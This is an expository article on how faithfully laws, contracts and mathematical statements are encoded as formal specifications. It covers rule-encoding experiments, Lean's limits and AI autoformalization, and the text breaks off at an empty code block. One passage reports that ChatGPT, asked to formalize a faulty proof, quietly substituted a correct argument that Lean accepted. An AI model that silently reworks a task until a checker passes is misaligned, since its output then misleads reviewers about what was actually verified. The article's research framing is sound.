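# How faithfully natural-language rules are translated into executable formal specifications

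## What it means to translate a rule into a formal specification

Laws, contracts, company policies and theorems begin in ordinary language, and people increasingly rewrite them in languages that a computer can run or check. A *formal specification* defines what must hold or what must be computed, in a language with exact rules of meaning. *Encoding* refers both to writing a natural-language rule in such a language and to the resulting text. When an AI system does the writing, it is usually called *autoformalization*.

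Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, trace the idea of translating legal rules into formal specifications back at least to a 1957 article by Layman Allen on symbolic logic as a drafting tool. Later work produced a logic program of the British Nationality Act and Catala, a programming language for statutes. Governments now use the term *rules as code* for publishing or maintaining laws and regulations in executable form, although Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, finds no settled agreement on what the term covers.

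In finance the counterpart is the *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers share) that holds and moves assets automatically. Ethereum's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares it to a vending machine: the right inputs guarantee a certain output, no seller takes part, and nobody can reverse the transaction. The guide's sample contract sells cupcakes and rejects any payment below 1 ether per cupcake. A buyer who sends 5 ether for one cupcake gets one cupcake and no change, because no line of the code returns the excess. Programmers often specify such contracts through *invariants*, properties that must stay true throughout a program. One invariant of this contract is that a purchase never changes the total number of cupcakes, and this holds even when a buyer overpays.

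Mathematicians use *proof assistants*, software that checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. The user writes the statement, then a proof that includes the steps a textbook would skip, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. The best-known proof assistant is Lean. According to its reference manual, Lean's core logic is simple enough for others to build independent versions of the kernel.

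### From intent to program

A rule starts as an intention, say about who should get a benefit, which someone puts into words. Someone else usually turns the words into a formal specification. Then a programmer writes a program that should meet the specification, or a mathematician writes a proof of the formal statement. Under rules as code, the last two stages often merge because the encoding is itself the program that computes the payment.

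Machines are good at the final step, checking a program against its formal specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, distinguishes tests, which cover finitely many inputs, from checks that run at every execution and from proofs, which cover all possible inputs. Dijkstra (1988), in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, called a program on its own no more than half a conjecture. The specification is the other half, and a verifier can determine whether the program satisfies it. Software can also check a specification by itself, for example for contradictory clauses.

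The earlier steps are different because one side of the comparison exists only in words or in somebody's head. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this may mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs twice, which gives 1, 3, 4. Only the person who asked can decide. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) treats the meaning of an informal request as the set of input–output pairs that the user intends, and counts a formalization as correct when it admits exactly that set. No algorithm can test whether the two sets are equal, since only the user knows the intended one.

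A statute has no user who can be asked what it was meant to say. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) points out that every legal encoding is an interpretation, and that only the judiciary can give an authentic one, which it does only for provisions that somebody litigates. Most clauses of most laws therefore have no official reading to grade an encoding against. Researchers instead use an *answer key*, a set of correct or official results, or *differential testing*, which means running two encodings of the same rule on the same inputs and examining where they disagree.

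### Faithful translation and silent divergence

A *faithful translation* is an encoding that gives the result the source rule requires in every case the rule settles. If the rule leaves a case open, no result is required, so an encoder who picks one has not mistranslated the rule, though the choice may still determine who gets paid. A *silent divergence* is a difference between the rule and its encoding that triggers no error message, failed test or failed proof.

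An encoding can diverge from the rule by allowing too much or too little. The literature calls these failures of soundness and completeness, but papers use the terms in opposite senses. *Contrapuntal Languages* calls a specification sound when everything it admits is intended, while Lahiri calls one sound when it rejects no valid program. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of allowing too much. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that requirement, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The encoder forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A specification is *vacuous* when a program can satisfy it this trivially, so that it constrains nothing of interest.

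The same work includes 182 pairs of requirement and specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One side of each pair has a deliberate defect. All 182 pass verification because the defects were chosen to pass, so the figure does not indicate how often such defects arise in practice. It does show that a successful proof is not evidence of a faithful translation.

### A benefit rule, encoded rightly and wrongly

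Consider an invented rule: "A resident whose annual income does not exceed 20,000 receives 100 a month, reduced by 1 for every full 500 of income above 15,000, unless the resident already receives a student grant." In the programming language Python, a short encoding is:

```
def monthly_benefit(resident, income, has_grant):
    if not resident or has_grant:
        return 0
    if income > 20000:
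        return 0
    return 100 - max(0, income - 15000) // 500
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder, so it counts full steps of 500. At an income of 15,900, the excess is 900, which contains one full step, so the payment is 99. At 20,000, the excess is 5,000, or ten steps, so the payment is 90.

Small changes to this function produce different rules. If an encoder reads "does not exceed" as "is less than" and writes `>=` instead of `>`, a resident who earns exactly 20,000 receives nothing instead of 90. Replacing `//` with `/` makes the reduction proportional, so an excess of 900 reduces the payment by 1.80, to 98.20. Counting each partial step as a full one reduces the payment to 98. Without `max(0, …)`, low earners have a negative excess and receive a bonus.

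| Encoding | Income 10,000 | Income 15,900 | Income 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the rule requires | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| "Less than 20,000" | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Proportional reduction | 100 | 98.20 | 90 |
| Every step begun | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| No lower limit on the excess | 110 | 99 | 90 |

All five versions run without an error message. A tester who tried only incomes of 15,000 and 18,000 would find that they agree, because both numbers are on a step boundary and far from the ceiling.

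The student grant raises a different difficulty. The variable `has_grant` is true or false, with no date attached, but whether someone "already receives" a grant depends on the date. Suppose a resident with a low income applies on 1 March and starts to receive a grant on 1 June. "Already" suggests that the condition applies only when the benefit begins, so the resident keeps 100 a month and has 1,200 after a year. The present tense of "receives" suggests that the condition must hold every month, so payments stop after May, at a total of 300. The rule's wording supports either reading, and whoever writes the code that fills in `has_grant` will choose between them, perhaps without noticing the ambiguity.

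### Misreadings, choices and faulty rules

It helps to separate three situations that all look alike from the outside, as a program that pays an unexpected amount.

One kind of error occurs when the encoder misreads a clear rule, as with the `>=` above. Vernie and Grabmair found a real example when they had nine language models encode ten provisions of European Union law. The directive on unfair contract terms protects consumers against terms that they did not individually negotiate. One model, Kimi K2.5, treated a term as not negotiated only if the supplier had drafted it in advance and could not prove that negotiation took place. According to Vernie and Grabmair, either condition is enough. In their test scenario, a gym manager improvises a clause that caps liability for injuries at €500 and cannot prove that it was negotiated. Under Kimi's encoding, the clause stands, but under two other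 models' encodings, it is unfair. One of those two models also shared a different mistake with Kimi about the same article. Comparing their two encodings does not reveal that mistake, because the comparison detects only disagreements.

In another, the rule is unclear and the encoder picks a reading, as with the date of the grant. In an example from the same study, four models encoded the EU's AI Act as prohibiting a system that infers people's race from their faces for police use, and four did not. They split over one exception, which four models read as covering any categorizing of biometric data for law enforcement and the other four read as covering only lawfully acquired data. Published legal commentary is also divided over the wording. The problem remains even when the legislator defines the terms. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev,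 Joosten and colleagues, 2025) examines the EU limit on lorry drivers' hours, which a digital recorder in the cab has to compute. The regulation defines the seemingly unambiguous term "driving time", but the coder still has to choose between readings, and disputes over such calculations have reached courts in Spain, France and Germany.

Some rules fail to express what their authors intended. Suppose the drafters of the invented benefit wanted it to shrink to nothing by the ceiling. A reduction of 10 for every full 500 would achieve this, because ten steps remove the whole 100. If a typist dropped a zero, the published reduction would be 1, a resident on 20,000 would get 90, and a faithful translation would reproduce the mistake. Real statutes contain worse errors. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) cites a Utah provision that the state's supreme court held "entirely inoperable" because its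 commands were irreconcilable, and a federal gambling statute that describes rules on tax reporting but cites the chapter on wagering taxes. Under the absurdity doctrine, which *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes, a judge may disregard or modify a provision whose result no reasonable person could endorse, but a program can do this only if somebody writes the doctrine into it.

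Who has to fix a problem in the specification depends on its source. A programmer can correct a misreading, but someone with authority has to choose what an unclear rule means, and the legislator or a court has to address a faulty one. Until then, people may treat the output as legally accurate whether or not it is, as Diver notes of benefits calculators.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed

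The same fault occurs in mathematics, even though it has no courts and far less ambiguity. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right and compiles, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's claim was about positive integers, so *Statement of Fermat's Last Theorem* in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, rules out only nontrivial solutions.

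Anyone who tried to prove the statement would discover this error, because Lean does not accept proofs of false statements. Errors that make a theorem easier are more dangerous. With "n = 4" in place of "n at least 3", and zero properly excluded, the statement is true and Fermat himself could prove it. Lean would accept the proof, and the file might well call it Fermat's Last Theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can write a complicated statement, call it TheRiemannHypothesis, and prove something that has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis.

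### The claim that a person need only read the statement

A common argument for formal methods is that a machine checks the program or proof, however long, so a person need only read the short formal statement at the top. In a thread on the Lean community's chat server where Böving (2025) described a similar tool, one participant explained that once a program called SafeVerify has matched a full proof against a small reference file, only the definitions and statements in the small file still need a human check. Anthropic relied on the same division of labour for its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean checked the proof's 13 million lines, and a separate tool, a comparator, confirmed that the theorem at the end matches Mathlib's own statement, which Mathlib's maintainers had already vetted.

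The mechanical part of this argument is strong but not perfect. Lean's July 2026 release notes record a fix for a kernel flaw that could have let a malicious program obtain a proof of any statement. The human part is much less certain. According to Lean's manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. Even after following the manual's strictest procedure, users still have to assume that the statement contains no human error.

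A formal statement can also be long, and even a short one can be hard to judge. In November 2026, by Xena's count, a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depended on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. Lahiri describes a two-line Dafny specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common, which expert reviewers labelled "strong". An empty list satisfies it whatever the inputs, because the specification requires every element of the result to be in both lists but doesn't require every shared element to be in the result. Evidence is therefore needed to establish whether reading a statement takes less effort than reading the argument behind it.

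### Why an error rate needs a denominator

The measured error rate of encodings depends on what one counts. For two of the faulty benefit programs, one could count errors across eligible residents, one at each whole-number income from 0 to 20,000, or across the rule's five parts: residence, the ceiling, the basic amount, the reduction and the grant exception.

| Measure | "Less than 20,000" | Proportional reduction |
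|---|---|---|
| Programs with an error | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Parts of the rule encoded wrongly | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Residents paid the wrong amount | 1 of 20,001 | 4,990 of 20,001 |
| Money underpaid each month | 90 of 1,977,590 | 2,495 of 1,977,590 |
| Largest monthly loss to one resident | 90 | just under 1 |

The two versions are equally bad if we count faulty programs or faulty clauses. If we count cases, the proportional version is wrong for a quarter of the residents and the other is wrong for almost nobody. But each resident in that quarter loses less than 1 a month, while the one resident at the ceiling loses the full amount. Real incomes are also not spread evenly. If a large employer pays a standard salary of exactly 20,000, the rare error becomes common with no change to the code.

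Vernie and Grabmair compared 304 pairs of encodings that overlapped enough for a meaningful comparison, and about half the pairs disagreed on at least one case. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with other models in 71% of its pairs and Qwen 3.5 in 32%, but those rates varied by at least 50 percentage points between provisions. The number of disputed cases in a single pair ranged over three orders of magnitude. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* cites an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of Australian copyright law. Allowing for differences in wording, they agreed on around 50% of the terms and on 3% of the rules.

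## Theoretical limits on checking a translation

A machine cannot prove that an encoding matches its source, because a proof connects one formal statement to another and a rule in ordinary language is not a formal statement. Coders who disagree about an encoding therefore cannot use such a proof to settle the disagreement.

Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, illustrate this with an invented traffic rule: anyone who drives in an industrial area while it rains may go at most 35 kilometres per hour. Let P stand for "you drive in an industrial area", Q for "it rains" and R for "your speed is at most 35". The rule becomes (P ∧ Q) → R, or "if P and Q, then R". This formula is exact, so a machine can prove that a driver complies at any speed when Q is false. But the formula doesn't determine whether fine droplets hanging in the air count as rain. A person or a sensor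 has to set Q to true or false before the rule can be applied to a case. Even "driving" is hard to measure, because a driver waiting at a red light is driving at speed zero, while one napping with the engine and air conditioning on isn't driving.

To prove that a program for the invented benefit in the previous section is faithful, someone needs a formal statement of the rule, for example that every eligible resident with an income of at most 20,000 gets a payment. A verifier can check the program against that statement, but a person wrote the statement after reading the same English sentence as the programmer. If both took "does not exceed" to mean "is less than", the program and the statement contain the same error and the proof succeeds. A third formal text, written to check the second, would also have to be checked against the English. The checking ends only when a person compares a formal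 text with the English and judges that they agree.

The regress rules out a proof of faithfulness, but not evidence of it, such as agreement between independently written encodings on many varied cases.

### Open texture and the appeal to arithmetic

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have an "open texture", meaning that they clearly cover some cases and leave others unsettled. His best-known example, from a 1958 essay, is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but roller skates and toy cars are less clear, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely does not help because the rule's drafter never considered them. Careful drafting reduces the problem but cannot remove it, since nobody can foresee every combination of facts and any definition of "vehicle" will itself contain general words.

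A program still has to return a result for the roller skates, and its output doesn't show that the case was open. Diver regards the openness of legal language as essential to law, because people have to interpret a rule in the context where they apply it. Legislators sometimes leave a phrase vague on purpose, when the parties cannot agree on more precise wording. If a coder then picks one reading, one party gets something it did not win in the legislature. Joosten and Montoya García would not use software for discretionary decisions at all, because a decision made by a fixed rule is no longer discretionary.

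Advocates of rules as code reply that much of the law is unlike the park rule. The OECD has encouraged governments to encode prescriptive rules that need little discretion. Tax and benefit law has many of these, with rates, thresholds and age limits, and applying a 12% rate to 30,000 always gives 3,600. This advice assumes that some rules require no interpretation, but in *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021), Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes "do not agree that any such rules in natural language exist". Grammar alone can make a rule ambiguous. Layman Allen, whose 1957 article started the field, and his co-author Saxon derived 48 readings from a two-sentence provision.

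Both sides can be right, because every rule may need interpretation somewhere while most of the people it covers are in situations that no competent reader would dispute. Under any sensible reading of the invented benefit rule, a resident of many years with an income of 12,000 who never had a student grant receives 100. Barraclough and his co-authors have a good argument against the idea that a coder merely transcribes the law, but it does not show how many payments depend on the coder's choices. Somebody would have to count them.

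### A nine-hour limit and a shift across midnight

The EU's limit on lorry drivers' hours is a good test of the appeal to arithmetic because it is short, it is numerical, and the law defines its terms. Article 6(1) of Regulation 561/2006 limits daily driving time to nine hours, but allows ten hours up to twice during the week. Daily driving time is the total time spent driving between one daily rest and the next rest. A week runs from 00:00 on Monday to 24:00 on Sunday.

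Suppose a driver who has already used two extensions in the first week sets off on Sunday evening and drives for nine and a half hours before resting on Monday morning. The driver will use one more extension later in the second week. The overnight drive also uses one extension, but it is unclear which week that extension counts towards.

| Week to which a program assigns the shift | Extensions in week 1 | Extensions in week 2 | Result |
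|---|---|---|---|
| The week in which it begins | 3 | 1 | Infringement |
| The week in which it ends | 2 | 2 | Legal |
| Both weeks | 3 | 2 | Infringement |
| Either week, as suits the driver | 2 | 2 | Legal |

Article 6(1) does not specify which row is right. Under Article 8(9), a weekly rest that falls in two weeks may count in either week, but not in both. A coder could apply the same rule to driving by analogy, or could infer that legislators would have repeated the rule if they had wanted it to cover driving. Both are ordinary legal arguments. Guintchev and colleagues list consistency, meaning the same outcome for substantially identical cases, among the requirements of legal certainty. Two police forces whose software followed different rows would violate this requirement.

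Even when all programmers agree, numerical rules can behave in ways that Joosten and Montoya García suspect their writers never noticed. Regulation 2016/799, which contains the EU's technical rules for the recorder in the cab, gives each clock minute the label of the longest unbroken activity within it. A minute between two driving minutes also counts as driving. Consider a lorry in a queue that moves for 35 seconds, stands for 85, and repeats this for an hour. It moves for 17.5 minutes in total. If each move falls inside one clock minute, every second minute counts as driving, and so do the minutes in between, so the recorder shows a full hour of driving. If the turn of the minute splits each move roughly in half, standing is the longest activity in every minute and the recorder shows no driving. Even with a perfectly faithful encoding, the driver's record can therefore depend on a few seconds'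 difference in timing.

### General rules and their exceptions

Coders can also agree on what every word means and still connect the provisions wrongly. Statutes usually state a general rule and put the exceptions elsewhere. Sarah Lawsky, a scholar of US tax law, argues in *A Logic for Statutes* (2017) that *default logic* represents this structure better than standard logic. In default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, a general rule holds unless an exception applies.

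Take two provisions:

1. A resident with a low income receives the benefit.
2. A person with a student grant does not receive the benefit.

Ana is a resident with a low income and a grant. If both provisions are encoded as ordinary if-then statements, the first implies that Ana receives the benefit and the second implies that she does not. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the encoding and the facts about Ana together also imply that a millionaire living abroad receives the benefit.

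The obvious repair is to write the exception into the first provision: "A resident with a low income *and no grant* receives the benefit." This gives the right result for Ana. But Ben is also a resident with a low income, and because his file contains nothing about grants, the repaired rule yields no result for him until somebody adds that he has no grant. The encoder also has to rewrite the general rule whenever the legislature adds an exception, perhaps in a different act. The formal text gradually stops matching the statute section by section, which makes it harder for a lawyer to compare the two.

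A default rule has three parts: what must be known, what must merely be consistent with everything known, and the conclusion. In Reiter's notation the first provision becomes

LowIncomeResident(x) : Benefit(x) / Benefit(x)

This means that if x is a low-income resident, and nothing known rules out that x receives the benefit, one may conclude that x receives it. The second provision stays an ordinary if-then statement. Ben now gets the benefit. For Ana, the second provision blocks the default, so no contradiction arises. If a grant later turns up in Ben's file, the conclusion about him is withdrawn. Standard logic does not allow this, because adding premises never removes a conclusion. If a third provision restored the benefit to grant holders with children, the second would have to become a default too, and the encoder would have to state which default takes priority. Catala, the programming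 language for statutes, is based on this kind of logic.

Default logic does not determine who has to prove what. Paying Ben means treating a blank in the file as "no grant", although the law may require applicants to show that they have none. The Python function in the previous section does the same implicitly, because Python treats an empty value of `has_grant` as false. Lawsky's proposal also applies only after somebody has settled what the words mean, so it does not resolve the roller skates example.

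### A translator that cannot exist

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, no perfect automatic translator can exist even for mathematics, whose terms are more precise than those of law. In its example, a hypothetical textbook picks a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number n, there is no smallest n without one, so r doesn't exist either.

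This happens with p = x₁ + x₂ − n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. A Lean version can still compile. Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for an empty set, so the code sets n to 0 and r to 1. Lean then accepts a valid proof about the number 1, although the textbook doesn't mention that number.

Lean's conventions for numbers cause errors in ordinary work too. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes how the AI system AlphaProof very quickly resolved an incorrect formal version of an inequality. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. For n = 100, this gives 100 instead of 1,000.

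The theorem concerns the general question of whether r exists for a given polynomial. With nine or more unknowns besides n, this is harder than the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer for all programs. An oracle that could answer every halting question could determine, for any single n, whether a search for a solution ever succeeds. But one would still have to check n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if the equation had a solution for every n, the checking would never end.

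Bastounis and colleagues then complicate the definition of n by alternating more conditions of the form "for every" and "there is". They measure difficulty by the number of nested limits that a computation needs. The halting problem needs one limit, because a computation can run the program and answer "it never stops" until the program stops. The answer is eventually right, but nobody can tell when it has become so. The question about r needs two limits, and for every higher number there is a version of the textbook passage that needs exactly that many. A translator that resolved the ambiguities in all the versions would have to solve a problem for which no finite number of limits is enough.

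The theorem assumes a translator that never answers "I don't know". For every polynomial and every level, the translator must either give a faithful translation or correctly report that none exists. The theorem does not apply to a translator that may abstain. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a translator will have to admit ignorance in many cases, and they leave the design of trustworthy ones to later work.

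They also assume that a passage about a nonexistent number has no faithful translation, which is disputable. Bertrand Russell proposed in 1905 that a sentence about "the so-and-so" asserts, among other things, that the so-and-so exists. On that reading the passage always has a translation: "there is a smallest such n, and the identity holds for the r it defines". If no such n exists, the translation is false, just as the passage is. The translator doesn't need to know whether n exists, and that harder question is left to whoever tries to prove the statement. The passage has only one meaning, unlike "already receives a grant", which is ambiguous.

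A theorem about the worst case gives no error rate for ordinary texts. It is compatible with a translator that fails on one real text in a billion and with one that fails on half of them. Similarly, the halting problem is unsolvable in general, yet Dafny's verifier routinely proves that ordinary loops end.

Bastounis and colleagues also describe a failure in practice. In 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations, relying mainly on other AI systems to check that they were faithful. According to Meta's paper, the system had formalized 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. These errors are much better evidence of unreliable translation than the theorem is. Human experts found them quickly, so these were not undecidable cases and the theorem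 does not explain them.

### What Lean checked in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is to determine whether smooth solutions always exist or can "blow up", with the fluid's speed becoming infinite at some point. On 8 September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI announced that a group of 10,000 AI agents had proved that blow-up can happen. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, the agents reached their result first, and GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The work produced a paper in English and a body of Lean code.

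Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the English and Lean versions differ. The first is a lemma that bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control m derivatives of the solution, the English version needs m + 4 derivatives of the input and the Lean version needs m + 5, so the Lean lemma is weaker. Both proofs sum infinitely many terms. The terms shrink like the inverse cube of their index in the English proof and like the inverse fourth power in the Lean proof, and this faster decay requires the extra derivative. The second difference is in a bound on the effect of pressure. In the paper, this bound depends on a measure of the difference between two velocity fields. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space, and its proof uses a different argument.

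Both mismatches are in intermediate steps of the written argument, not in the main theorem, which Bastounis and colleagues agree the Lean code shows to be correct. They argue that the Lean code gives no assurance that the English proof is right, because an AI system can revise the code until Lean accepts it without preserving the original reasoning. They do not claim that the English proof is wrong.

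For example, in a small experiment they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the polynomial equals 1 there. ChatGPT found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true and Lean checked it, but the written proof is still wrong.

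A mismatch with the prose therefore does not invalidate Lean's check, because Lean derives the final theorem from the steps in the code. A weaker lemma is enough if the later steps need nothing stronger. Anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the missing derivative, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with four derivatives has to check the English proof.

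Xena takes a similar middle position on AI-written Lean code in general, saying that it carries an important signal but that readers have to run some tests before they rely on it. One test is whether the code states the paper's main theorem. In about 38 of 290 cases from OpenAI's October release it does not, according to a passage from Xena quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). The Navier–Stokes code does better on this test. It is in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository, whose description lists two results, options C and D of the official problem. They show, for unbounded space and for a periodic setting respectively, that there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution of the required kind lasts forever.

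The dispute over the headline theorem was about the official problem. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had in mind a fluid with no external force. The statement Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Institute in 2000 allows one. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not. Three other mathematicians proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. Comparing the Lean theorem with Fefferman's statement would not have exposed the difference from the problem experts had in mind, because the theorem matches the statement. Natalini (2026) reports in *Problemi del millennio* that in November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published a proof of blow-up without any external force.

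## Experiments in which several people encode the same law

The most direct way to find out how much an encoding depends on the encoder is to have several people encode the same law and compare the results. Four groups of researchers have done this, using speed limits, Australian copyright law, American bankruptcy law and extracts from the Italian codes.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

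For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti had 52 programmers encode a speed limit, a rule that hardly seems to need interpreting. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the programmers the data. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that compared the car's speed with the limit and issued mock tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, the totals ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

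Part of the variation came from how much speeding each program tolerated. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) explains that a program could enforce the letter of the law and punish every excess, or follow the law's intent and let minor ones pass. Programmers also had to decide what counts as one offence, because a sensor inside a car can track its speed continuously, which a police officer with a speed gun cannot do. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) quotes the researchers asking whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence or a run of such readings is a single offence, and whether a longer run is a worse offence.

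An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the limit is 50 and a sensor takes ten readings, one per second: 49, 51, 52, 51, 50, 51, 58, 57, 49, 48.

| What the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 50 | 6 |
| Every unbroken run above 50 | 2 |
| Every run above 50, ignoring a dip of one reading | 1 |
| Every unbroken run above 55 | 1 |
| Every unbroken run above 60 | 0 |

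The first count also depends on how often the sensor takes readings, and doubling that rate would roughly double the number of tickets for the same drive.

Nobody can say which of the 52 totals was correct, so the experiment shows how much the readings varied but gives no error rate. The strictest program is not necessarily the most faithful. The test car exceeded the speed limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit, and police usually allow a few miles per hour over for such reasons. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that this kind of leeway is valuable and that automated systems should preserve it.

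One subgroup of the programmers worked from a specification that had been through legal review. Their programs still differed from one another, but less than the others did. None of the 52 programmers had legal training, which leaves open whether lawyers would have agreed more.

### Agreeing on terms before writing rules

The coders in the copyright experiment did have legal training. In late 2020, three research assistants independently encoded four sections of Australia's Copyright Act in one week and three other sections the next, with up to seven and a half hours for each batch. The first batch contained exceptions to infringement, such as fair dealing for research or study, and the second covered what copyright consists of and what infringes it. Alice Witt presented this work at a 2021 conference on AI and law. *ICAIL 2021* is a blog post by someone who heard the presentation.

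The three coders wrote in Turnip, a language for rules about duties, permissions and exceptions. A Turnip coder first defines terms, mostly statements that can be true or false, such as "the dealing is for the purpose of research", and then combines them into if-then rules. Before the second week, the coders met for two hours and drafted a shared list of key terms.

A program measured similarity by comparing the coders' files two at a time. It divided the number of terms that appeared in both files by the average number of terms in the two files, and it did the same for rules. If one coder had defined 40 terms, another 60, and five were the same, the similarity would be 5/50, or 10%. Witt's team then cleaned the files by standardizing capital letters and tenses, deleting words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run. After that, they ran the comparison again.

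| Average similarity between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

(None of these averages matches the 50% and 3% that *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* gives, apparently for the same experiment.)

Cleaning alone raised the similarity of terms in the first week from 4% to 40%, which means that much of the apparent disagreement was about how to write names. The meeting also had a large effect on terms, which *ICAIL 2021* notes is unsurprising because the coders had just agreed on them.

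The rise in matching rules may be a by-product of the rise in matching terms, since two rules can match only if all their terms match. In a crude model where every rule contains three terms and each term matches independently, raising the share of matching terms from 40% to 85% would raise the share of matching rules from about 6% to about 61%, even if the coders got no better at combining terms. The actual increase, from 17% to 39%, was smaller. The two weeks also involved different provisions, and there was no comparison group that skipped the meeting, so the second batch may have been easier to encode alike.

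The clearest result is that three colleagues still had fewer than 40% of their rules in common after the meeting, despite similar training, a common vocabulary and cleaned-up files.

### Similar code and correct code

Coders can agree about the law and still get a low similarity score. In Turnip, "if A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or as two, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". Both versions always give the same results, but a comparison of the text counts them as different. *ICAIL 2021* objects that the measure cannot distinguish code that looks different from code that behaves differently. A high score does not establish correctness, because coders can misread the law in the same way.

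Two differences between the copyright coders' encodings show why the encodings' behaviour matters. One coder used a single term for "research or study", while another split it into several. Witt's team preferred the finer version because an Australian court had considered research and study separately. But either purpose is enough for the exception, so the two encodings give the same answer unless another rule distinguishes research from study. The other difference is more serious. The Act lists matters that a decision-maker must consider when judging whether a dealing is fair, but one of the three coders encoded them as plain terms instead of duties, so that version doesn't require anyone to consider them.

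Witt's team did not claim to have measured correctness, and held that only courts can settle what a statute means. The post *ICAIL 2021* rejects that view. It argues that officials enforce laws every day that no court has interpreted, and that an undisputed reading is authoritative enough to test against. It adds that a disputed provision is a strange choice for an experiment on whether code matches the law. The post proposes telling coders how the rules should behave, but not how to write the code, and then testing whether the code behaves that way.

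The proposed design would measure coding mistakes better, but it would leave out the coder's own choice of reading, which real projects cannot avoid. Witt's design addresses the narrower practical question of whether several people can divide up a statute and merge their files afterwards. Names matter for merging because a rule that concludes `researchPurpose` cannot trigger one that requires `purposeOfResearch`. Spending two hours agreeing on terms is probably worthwhile for that purpose.

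The coders also put an asterisk in the description of vague terms, such as "sufficient acknowledgment of the work", to show that a person would have to interpret them. This let the coders avoid settling open questions. None of the similarity figures reflect whether they marked the same terms.

### A bankruptcy statute with a right answer

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) chose a text that let them count errors as well as differences. Under the US Bankruptcy Code, bankruptcy does not cancel debts for fraud or for family support such as child support. It also does not cancel certain education debts, unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt needs a separate assessment but disagree about what undue hardship is.

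Nineteen computer scientists, mostly students, and six law students formed 15 teams. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. Every team built a web page that asks a debtor questions and then predicts whether the statute applies. The teams could search the internet and had up to five hours, including a warm-up exercise, but all finished early.

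Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice about the three kinds of debt. Some teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy, so their tools didn't ask those users about their other debts. Several teams connected unrelated provisions and concluded that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One pair remarked that this didn't seem right but decided that it followed from the text.

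A simplified version of the first mistake looks like this in Python:

```
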